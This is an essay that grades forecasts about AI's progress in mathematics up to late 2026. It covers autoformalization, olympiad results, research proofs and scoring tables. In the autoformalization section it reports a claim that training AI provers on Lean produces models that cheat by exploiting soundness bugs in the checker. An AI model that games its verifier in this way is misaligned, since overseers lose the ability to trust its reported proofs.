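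In *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), Tao made a forecast for a much nearer date. He expected "2026-level AI", used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers and internet search, to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. There is no set standard for what counts as trustworthy. The description fits AI in 2026 well when it is used with a proof checker, and may be too modest, since AI did most of the mathematics in several cases. It fits less well without a proof checker, given the three retractions from OpenAI's October release.

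Kevin Buzzard doubted in July 2025 that an AI with a gold-medal olympiad score would help research mathematicians. He had won gold himself as a schoolboy, and recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge he could not help the researchers there. He attached no date to the comparison. It held up well for about six months, since Litt was still rating AI's solutions to open problems at olympiad level in January 2026, but it predicted the rest of that year poorly. A language model has already read much of the research literature, which a student with a medal needs years of study to reach.

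Among the much bolder predictions from early 2025 was a scenario the writer L Rudolf L published that February, in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize Problem almost entirely with AI in 2025 or 2026. The scenario was right about the date but wrong about the company, and Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof makes it debatable whether AI did almost all of the work.

By July 2026, at least one leading mathematician had gone further than Litt. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. "Very shortly" is too vague to score, though few people would take it to mean as long as ten years.

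### Hilton's case for mathematics first

After the 2025 olympiad, the AI safety theorist Jacob Hilton wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He argued that AI could become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. His forecast leaves out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

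Hilton's main reason was that a program can check mathematics with little effort. AI had become superhuman at board games and video games with fairly little research once it had an automatic score to learn from. No score for managing a small business is as reliable and easy to compute. To learn mathematics, AI would also need a large supply of suitable problems and reliable translation from prose into formal language, and he thought current models were close to providing both.

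Hilton also roughly estimated AI companies' share of the world economy. Their revenue was about 0.01% of world output in 2025. Even if it grew tenfold every four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, it would be only about 1% by 2033.

One reader thought AI could learn to check prose proofs well enough without translating them into a formal language. If that skill carried over to other work that is fairly easy to check, such as much of programming, mathematics would have less of a lead. Another reader objected that mathematicians often lack good questions rather than proofs, and a proof checker can't identify which questions are good.

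Hilton gave an unusually clear definition of "vastly superhuman". Within a couple of hours, the AI would return a formal proof or disproof of any statement that a human mathematician could have proved or disproved informally in about ten years. This is still hard to test, because nobody knows which unsolved problems a person could solve in ten years. OpenAI claimed full solutions to only about 6% of the problems it tried for its October release, so its system fell short of Hilton's standard unless nearly all the other problems would have taken a person more than ten years.

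Hilton called his scenario plausible but gave no probability. His window runs from about 2029 to 2033. The order he predicted looks right so far, and mathematics has moved faster than his scenario required.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, complexity theorists who both believe that P and NP are different, disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. On November 25, 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Fortnow saw no good approach to the problem and stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

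A proof next year would show that Fortnow was wrong, but it would take much longer to show that Aaronson was wrong, because "not far" has no deadline. They could bet on their disagreement if each gave a probability of a proof by the same date. Suppose Aaronson gave a 50% chance of a proof by the end of 2030 and Fortnow gave 10%. Fortnow could then offer the same three-to-one odds that Litt gave Besiroglu, and both would expect to make money.

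## Did a superhuman AI mathematician arrive when Szegedy said it would?

Christian Szegedy predicted that a superhuman AI mathematician, which he defined as an AI that can solve problems people can't, would arrive in 2026. By that definition, he was right about the date. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Szegedy was only partly right about how it would happen. He thought AI would reach that level by translating the mathematical literature into formal language and learning from it. Instead, general models produced many of the leading results, and in several cases Lean only checked the finished proof.

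### From "the next decade" to 2026

Szegedy is a machine learning researcher who was at Google when he first set out his argument. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning "in the next decade". He argued that the best way to achieve this was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He knew that many people expected general reasoning to take decades or centuries, and cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

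That decade ends in mid-2029, or in mid-2030 if it starts with the conference version, Szegedy (2020). In *The AI Mathematician*, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2024) gave Szegedy's date for theorem proving as 2030 and called it "over-optimistic".

Szegedy later chose a much earlier date. *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that* (Science News, early 2026) reports his prediction that AI would solve problems humans can't "this year", and adds that this hadn't happened so far. That May, the podcast The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026) discussed his bet with the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026. The two men do not seem to have published the stake, the exact terms or a result. "By 2026" could mean before the year began, though Szegedy's "this year" suggests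 he had until the end of it.

Szegedy's reasons had changed less than his dates. In TWIML AI Podcast's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasted the error-prone reasoning of language models with formal reasoning that a machine can verify. He argued that training on verified data could enable models to surpass human scientists in specialized fields. By the following May he was working at Math, Inc., the company behind Gauss.

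### How the loop works

AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, but Szegedy thought mathematics had no equivalent. Without an opponent to beat, a prover working alone has no basis for choosing which of endlessly many true statements to prove. He wanted to take worthwhile problems from the human literature. People had formalized only a tiny part of it, so an AI would have to translate the rest into formal language.

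The simplest version of his plan has a translator and a prover that improve each other:

| Step | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The translator turns a sentence from a paper into several possible formal statements | Enough matched examples to start with | The first translator is too weak to get the loop going |
| The prover tries to prove or refute each one | Proofs within its reach | Most candidates are false or too hard, and progress stops |
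| The system keeps a statement that it can prove and that isn't trivial | A test of whether the statement means what the paper meant | Wrong translations become training data and produce worse ones |
| Both parts train on the results and move to harder text | Skills that carry over to new areas | The system masters one area and never gets into the next |

A better prover can fill larger gaps in a paper's argument, and a better translator gives the prover more to learn from. Szegedy therefore thought it would be easier to build one system that did both jobs than a system for either alone.

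Szegedy also thought that direct translation would be too brittle, because a paper may rely on a definition from a textbook or use one word in slightly different senses. He proposed that the translator read an image of the page and predict only an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly locates the correct formal statement in a space where statements with similar meanings are close together. The prover would start from known theorems and derive new ones closer to that location. If one was close enough and wasn't trivial, the system would accept it as the translation. Every candidate would already have a proof, and a slightly inaccurate translator could still be useful. However, the system could also accept a true theorem that was similar to the one in the paper but not equivalent to it.

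### Why mistranslation is the main danger

Suppose a textbook states that the sum of two odd numbers is even. If the translator writes "the sum of two odd numbers is odd", the prover can refute it. If it writes "the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number", the system can detect that the proof never uses oddness. Neither check catches the mistranslation "the sum of two odd primes is even". It covers only primes, but it is true and its proof uses oddness.

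Szegedy proposed filtering out statements that are false, that are suspiciously long, or that the system can prove without the earlier results the paper relies on. The system could also translate a formal statement back into prose and compare that with the original, which might catch the stray "primes". He still called filtering "one of the most critical and weakest" points of the proposal.

The danger grows with the difficulty of the material. Suppose the translator gets 60 of 100 statements right. On easy material, the prover might prove 30 of those, plus four of the 40 mistranslations that happen to be true. About 88% of the new training data would then be correct, compared with 60% of the translator's own output, so the translator should improve. A mistranslation is often much easier to prove than the real theorem, so on hard material the prover might prove only one of the 60 correct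 statements but still prove the same four mistranslations, which would make 80% of the new data wrong.

According to a Lean forum thread by Huschenbeth (2026), Szegedy has since argued that the long-term stability of a theory protects it, apparently because a bad definition will sooner or later cause trouble for the results built on it. Huschenbeth saw the point but thought people would still be needed to verify formal statements. The protection is strongest for definitions that many other results use, and weak for a final theorem that nobody builds on.

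Checking that a formalization means the same as the original remains a problem. Patrick Shafto's slides for the Topos Institute (2026) list four challenges for large-scale autoformalization, and the first is "Is the formalization the same?" Shafto also noted that the impressive advances of 2025 still needed people to check and correct translations.

Training a prover also risks teaching the AI to fool the checker. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas describe their $256 bet on a conjecture about such bugs. Max, who is betting that the conjecture will come true, argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on Lean and that this kind of training "consistently produces models that cheat".

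### What counts as superhuman?

In *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, Lovre isn't too concerned about the exact definition of a superhuman AI mathematician, because an AI that meets any reasonable definition should far exceed it within a year or two. That may be true, but the definition matters a great deal to a bet that ends this month.

| What the AI must do | Has AI done it by early December 2026? |
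|---|---|
| Solve problems people can't (Szegedy) | Yes |
| Prove given statements better than any person | Probably |
| Prove more theorems than people have (Sanjeev Arora) | No, unless trivial theorems count |
| Also choose the problems and build new theories | No |

The Jacobian conjecture is a cleaner case than the Riemann proof, which a person guided. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample alone, and Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had located it. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has an inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In Claude's example the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Fortune (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard saw the result as a sign that language models could eventually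 become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had warned about. Buzzard apparently did not think in July that one had arrived.

The second definition is harder to judge because AI can do brilliantly on one problem and fail badly on the next. To deal with this unevenness, the Manifold market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* uses the test of whether people would consider a human with the AI's abilities the greatest mathematician, or at least the greatest raw talent, of all time. The test doesn't count skill at knowing which questions to ask.

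For much of 2026 the answer was no. Nature reported in May that current models could write proofs of at most three or four pages, though Google was testing better ones internally. In August Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, still judged AI to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By early December the answer was "probably". Anthropic's models alone had settled the Jacobian conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem in under five months, and a person with that record would have a strong claim to be the greatest problem solver in history. The answer is not a firm yes because nobody has compared AI with the best specialists on a large, fixed set of research problems. There is also no sign that AI meets Jacob Hilton's much stricter standard of matching ten years of human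 work within hours.

Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, would measure how much mathematics an AI produces. In 2019 Szegedy counted about 30,000 theorems in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture and the libraries it uses, and the proof had taken over 20 person-years. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains almost as many intermediate theorems and took 11 days. But a simple program could beat the human total by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, so the count means little unless the theorems are worth having. The AI-written Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the Stacks Project and the Riemann hypothesis comes to about 46 million lines. That is less than half a percent of Jared Duker Lichtman's estimate for all known mathematics, and most of the code proves things people already knew.

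Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports that Arora also expects AI to take over posing the questions, writing the papers and reviewing them for other AI mathematicians. Szegedy's 2019 paper instead has mathematicians pose interesting problems and give the system broad directions, and he told Science News that their job would be to steer AI toward "the areas that we actually care about".

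A definition that includes theory building is therefore stricter than Szegedy's, but closer to what many mathematicians value. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a paper whose real innovation was a new language, especially two definitions, rather than its main theorem. One of those definitions became the "magic ingredient" in Bessis's solution of a classical problem, and the language appeared in a 700-page book. No AI is known to have invented a theory that mathematicians have adopted in this way. Even the Jacobian problem came from a person, Akhil Mathew, who told Fortune that AI proofs tend to provide the "how" without the "why".

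### Was the date right?

On Szegedy's own definition, his 2026 date was right, and his 2019 forecast for mathematics came true more than two years before its deadline. Both are probably right on the second definition too. If the AI has to build theories, the 2026 date will almost certainly prove wrong, but the 2019 forecast could still come true. The 2019 paper also predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning, which success in mathematics can't settle.

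Szegedy deserves a good deal of credit for the earlier forecast, because the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 did not expect AI to routinely prove publishable theorems until at least the 2040s. The 2026 date is harder to score because he gave no probability, and Chollet's side of the bet depends on a definition that neither man seems to have published.

### Was the route right?

AlphaProof followed the first half of the loop by training on about a million machine-translated problems. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement does not describe the second half, in which the stronger prover improves the translator. Mistranslation does less harm without that half, because a prover can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong statement, but training the translator on it would reinforce the error.

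AxiomProver is also much like Szegedy's plan, since it starts by translating prose into Lean, but general models reached the olympiad gold cutoff first.

Szegedy expected autoformalization to come first, with human or superhuman problem solving "very soon after", but the order was often reversed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to an account quoted by skybrian (2026) and evidently written by Buzzard, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced on June 26 that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof of the result. It included a proof from global class field theory that the writer had considered a "fantasy" to formalize only a year before. Szegedy had expected AI to learn mathematics through formalization, but here a general model had become good enough at mathematics and programming to formalize the proof.

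Several of his technical choices also proved unnecessary. He favored page images over text and expected direct translation to fail, but by 2022 he had co-authored a paper in which language models translated problems directly (Rute 2022, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*). One of its examples was a perfect translation of a grade school problem, a kind of mathematics nobody had bothered to formalize. Szegedy also preferred older proof assistants to Lean, which had no large library in 2019, though he correctly expected the choice to matter little if the AI was strong enough.

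A rival forecast was closer about how AI would get there. In *Forward looking*, An predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would write and check research proofs better than the median professional mathematician, and would do so in ordinary prose rather than Lean. The prediction about writing looks right, but the one about checking is less certain, since nobody caught the sign error in OpenAI's October papers until after their release.

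Szegedy was most clearly right about the need for a checker. Without Lean, hardly anyone could have trusted a proof as long as the Riemann one. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes the same point about a $1,000 Erdős problem that two mathematicians solved with a Lean proof written by ChatGPT. Without the verifier, he writes, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. In that case a general model wrote the proof and Lean checked it, without Szegedy's loop.

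In May 2026 Szegedy still thought AI needed better verification and a much larger formal library, according to The Information Bottleneck, which also discussed making Mathlib 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The Riemann proof arrived six months later. The new code for that proof, the Stacks Project and Fermat's Last Theorem combined was only about 20 times the size of Mathlib, and most of it was not in any shared library.

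Formal proofs may still have done more for the general models than the public record shows. A model that can write 17 million lines of Lean was probably trained extensively to write it, and that training may have included something like Szegedy's loop. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published enough about its training to tell.

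## Were the forecasts too slow, and why?

Most forecasts about AI and mathematics since 2016 were too slow, several by more than 20 years. Much of this error arose because forecasters projected old rates of progress and assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. This doesn't prove that forecasters always underestimate AI, because most of the errors come from one surge of progress in 2025 and 2026, and many forecasts that may turn out too fast have not reached their dates yet. In a famous error in the other direction, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem within ten years, but it took almost 40.

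### The record in one table

The table lists the main forecasts in the order people made them. "Too slow" means AI reached the milestone before the forecast date. For forecasts stated as probabilities, the last column gives the logarithmic penalty in bits. Two rows draw on *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of AI forecasts.

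| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Important theorem by 1967 | 1996, on a generous reading | 29 years too fast |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Match the best Putnam students in 2050 or 2060 | Late 2025 | 24 or 34 years too slow |
| AI researchers | 2019 | The same, in 2031 or 2032 | Late 2025 | 5 or 6 years too slow |
| Hypermind crowd | August 2021 | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
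| Metaculus crowd | November 2021 | Open-source olympiad gold in 2039 | November 2025, if DeepSeek's model counts | 13 years too slow |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | 2.6 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | 3.6 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 4% for the hardest olympiad problem by 2025 | Did not happen | 0.06 bits |
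| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | 5.4 bits |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | 3.5 bits |
| Tao | 2023 | "Trustworthy co-author" by 2026 | Broadly true | Small |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Long-standing open problem in 2050 | November 2026, if the Riemann proof counts | 24 years too slow |
| Buzzard | 2024 | Part of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by about 2029 | All of it, August 2026 | About 3 years too slow |
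| AI researchers | December 2024 | Long-standing open problem in about 2054 | November 2026, if the Riemann proof counts | 28 years too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | Around January 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Litt | March 2025 | 25% for *Annals*-quality papers by March 2030 | Conceded in August 2026 | 2 bits, if it counts |
| Metaculus crowd | July 2025 | Riemann hypothesis settled in April 2044 | November 2026 | 17 years too slow |
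| Epoch AI | July 2025 | 5% for a language model solving olympiad problem 3 or 6 | Happened | 4.3 bits |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | 62 points too low |
| Szegedy | Early 2026 | Superhuman mathematician in 2026 | November 2026, on his definition | None |

Of the 19 forecasts since 2016, 15 were too slow or gave a low probability to something that happened. The other four were about right.

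### What the olympiad penalties can show

The penalties for olympiad gold are a fair way to compare forecasts of that one event. The superforecasters' penalty was 2.8 bits larger than Yudkowsky's because he gave it seven times the probability they did.

You can't tell from the penalties who is well calibrated. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 8% likely, for example, about 8% happen. If such a forecaster gives 8% to each of 12 unrelated events, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them happens, so Christiano could be perfectly calibrated. You would need dozens of his forecasts on unrelated events to find out.

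Adding more questions about the same surge of progress helps little in judging whether forecasts were too slow. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to each of ten milestones, and all ten depend on a single breakthrough that has an 8% chance. If the breakthrough comes, the forecaster loses 36 bits on a logarithmic score and looks badly wrong, even though the 8% was correct. The chance of all ten happening was also 8%, whereas it would have been about one in 90 billion if the milestones had been unrelated.

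The 15 slow forecasts in the table depend on perhaps five developments: the jump on MATH in 2022, the contest results of 2025, the rise on FrontierMath, the Fermat formalization and the research proofs of 2026. If each had independently been equally likely to come early or late, all five would have come early about 3% of the time, which is decent evidence that the forecasts were too slow. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, though, because better language models were behind all five developments, so even these weren't really separate events.

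### Why the record may exaggerate the slowness

If a forecast gives a date of 2044, an earlier result would show that it was too slow, but we can't know that it was too fast until 2044. Eight of the 15 slow forecasts had dates after 2026, so they could be included in the table only if they were too slow. Metaculus forecasters expected an answer to P versus NP in 2072, and we can't tell yet whether that was too early. Of the forecasts whose dates have passed, six were too slow, but five of those were about the July 2025 olympiad.

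Whether forecasts look too slow or too fast also depends on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction of olympiad gold came true. The other four were all too fast, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

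The same people can predict progress too late in one area and too early in another. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by about 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Asterisk counted neither as achieved in 2023. The Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark scores but was too optimistic about some other measures, and Prieto found that those errors tended to be large. Forecasts on an earlier series of 34 Metaculus questions showed no bias either way.

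The recent forecast *AI 2027* was too fast. It is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70% to 90%. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

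People can also forget that they underestimated AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have called AI solving Millennium Prize Problems a reason to panic. He complains that people who once denied AI could do such things now say nobody ever denied it. Few of those skeptics wrote down a date or a probability, so their mistakes are missing from the table.

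### The prediction of 1957

Herbert Simon presented the prediction on November 14, 1957, in a talk he wrote with Allen Newell. They also expected that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and write music of real aesthetic value. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons. They and J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of theorems, other programs played fair checkers and composed music, and research was moving quickly. But Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few".

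The mathematician Richard Bellman was unimpressed by Simon and Newell's predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958) took him to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered those charges in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*.

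A computer did help to find a new result before the deadline, in 1966, when somebody using an interactive prover noticed that one of its equations answered an open question. The four colour proof followed in 1976, but the computer only checked 1,476 cases that mathematicians had prepared. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, thinks the prediction came true in 1996, when the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture.

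The conjecture is about three equations with two operations, + and n. Two of them say that the order and grouping of additions do not matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

All three are true in ordinary logic, also called Boolean algebra, if + means "or" and n means "not". The conjecture was that anything obeying these three equations must obey all the laws of Boolean algebra. EQP found a 15-line proof after running for eight days. People had already narrowed the problem. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, a researcher named Winker had shown by hand in the early 1980s that proving either of two simple conditions would be enough.

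By Beeson's reading, the prediction was 29 years too fast. Colton read it more strictly in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. The prediction's wording was "discover and prove", and some years after EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, Colton concluded that no computer had done both for a theorem that mathematicians considered important. A person had discovered the Robbins conjecture. By Colton's reading, the prediction may still not have come true 59 years after its deadline, because people also posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026.

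In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon), Simon still called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. A computer had beaten the world chess champion the year before, so he had a point about the direction of progress, but his dates were wrong by decades.

Failed forecasts like these probably made later forecasters more cautious. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI predictions, found that researchers had learned by the mid-1970s to guard against overoptimism. Doubters in the 2022 forecasting tournament were still citing the field's early mistakes. Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate how widespread the early hype was. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

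### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

In his October 2026 review, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who read a company leader's "in six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
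|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
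| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was further off than it looks, because AI had passed his figure for 2026 a year early. His forecast was still higher than most on the panel he had joined. His forecast of six hours for task length looked on track, and he was also right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

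Todd considers mathematics the subject in which almost nobody predicted AI's progress. The exceptions he names include Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Demis Hassabis. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Hassabis said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. He was close on the date, but the Navier-Stokes result announced about 20 months later came from OpenAI.

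Todd's review covers only 18 months, and he chose which forecasts to include. The AI Digest survey is a useful check on it. Its respondents predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, months before Todd made his forecast. Forecasts were therefore often too slow, but not always, even for the same benchmark.

### Old rates of progress and new money

Todd blames some of his errors on his choice of trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued.

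Todd had also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal in size to a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while doubling the score each year gives 32%.

The best-documented case of a trend-based forecast being too slow comes from software. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the evaluator METR, forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best model's limit was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by year's end, and Cotra raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra raised her forecast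 to more than 100 hours, with ten months of the year left.

Extrapolating trends can still help forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that extended the current trend beat individual participants. AI Digest's respondents underestimated scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Epoch AI thinks one reason is that they didn't extrapolate from past scores. Extrapolation failed when forecasters relied on a long-run average after progress had sped up.

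Investment is a plausible cause of that speedup, but the evidence that forecasters overlooked it is indirect. Many of AI Digest's respondents assumed that AI companies' revenue would double or triple in 2025. It grew about 4.8-fold, and higher revenue helps companies buy more computing power. But Metaculus forecasters had overestimated growth in computing power. Some of their questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so those questions are weak evidence about AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who predicted AI spending well also predicted AI's progress in mathematics well.

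### What is hard for people

There is better evidence that forecasters confused what is hard for people with what is hard for machines. Litt had judged the difficulty of research partly by how long it takes people, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to prove theorems routinely before it solved a famous open problem.

In August 2025 Epoch AI argued that we had learned little about AI's progress from its gold-medal scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, but 2025 was only the second year since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or lower on Evan Chen's difficulty scale. AI could already solve problems like these. Google's Deep Think had solved a USA olympiad problem rated 30 in May, and the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when given four attempts. The remaining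 problem was much harder than any that AI had solved.

The ratings were also a poor guide to which of the five problems AI would find hard. Problem 1, which had kept Seed-Prover from a gold-medal score, was rated only 5, but no public model solved it. Problem 3 was rated 25, even though an obvious approach works on it. Its condition holds for every pair of positive whole numbers, so a contestant can learn a lot right away by trying prime numbers.

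Epoch AI makes a good case that the result was not a leap in the difficulty of problems AI could solve. This also helps explain why so many forecasts underestimated the chance of gold. People who assumed an AI would need the creativity of a top contestant overestimated what the medal required.

But the result did show progress in reliability, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Each company's model had one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program could check. Research proofs need the same reliability over much longer arguments. Anyone who expected slow progress because of Epoch AI's title, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, would have been badly wrong about 2026.

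### Missing methods and strict rules

Some forecasters expected AI to need a new method first. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued this, and a Vox column about the tournament describes a later version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that people pick up small improvements as they work, and he saw no easy way to give models the same ability.

Forecasters who thought a new method would be needed were partly right. OpenAI said its 2025 olympiad model used new techniques for tasks that are hard to check, and models that reason at length before answering barely existed in 2022. These forecasters wrongly assumed that new methods would take a long time to arrive, though that mistake may have been hard to avoid. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson writes that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted the success of neural networks.

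Some forecasts were low because of the rules for resolving the question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the question counted only solutions that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognized, and Clay's two-year wait all but ruled out recognition by then. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

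The 2% forecast therefore still looks good, although AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. Todd gave 7% for the same deadline and calls his estimate "woefully off". If he was answering the panel's question, his log loss will probably be only 0.1 bits.

However, strict rules cannot explain most of the slowness. A two-year wait makes little difference to a forecast for 2040, yet *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave only a 60% chance by then. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. The AI researchers who expected an open problem to be solved in the 2050s had no prize rule to consider.

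A milestone's rules can also affect how accurate a forecast looks afterwards. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* describes a milestone that required AI to write sorting code from only a specification and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could write the code, but it had probably seen the same algorithm in its training data, and the two scorers disagreed about whether this broke the rules.

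### What forecasters do differently now

Forecasters now put more effort into checking their old predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record makes the failures harder to forget, but a 48% hit rate is weak evidence about calibration without a probability for each forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute will question the same panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters for three years and have them explain their answers, so researchers can see whether they change their minds after a surprise. The institute corrected its report after a reader found an error in how it had presented one question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

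More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The two groups' forecasts for olympiad gold differed by a similar amount.

Some forecasters use their errors to adjust their dates for later events. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid rise to superintelligence in *AI 2027* would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect it to take longer still if growth in computing power and research staff slows. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes about trends at the end of 2025.

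Better forecasts may also need better measures of difficulty. Only 19 of METR's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and by February 2026 the best model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team of people would need, since a team can divide up most long projects. Cotra thinks mathematics may be an exception, because one person's year of work on a hard conjecture might not divide into shorter tasks.
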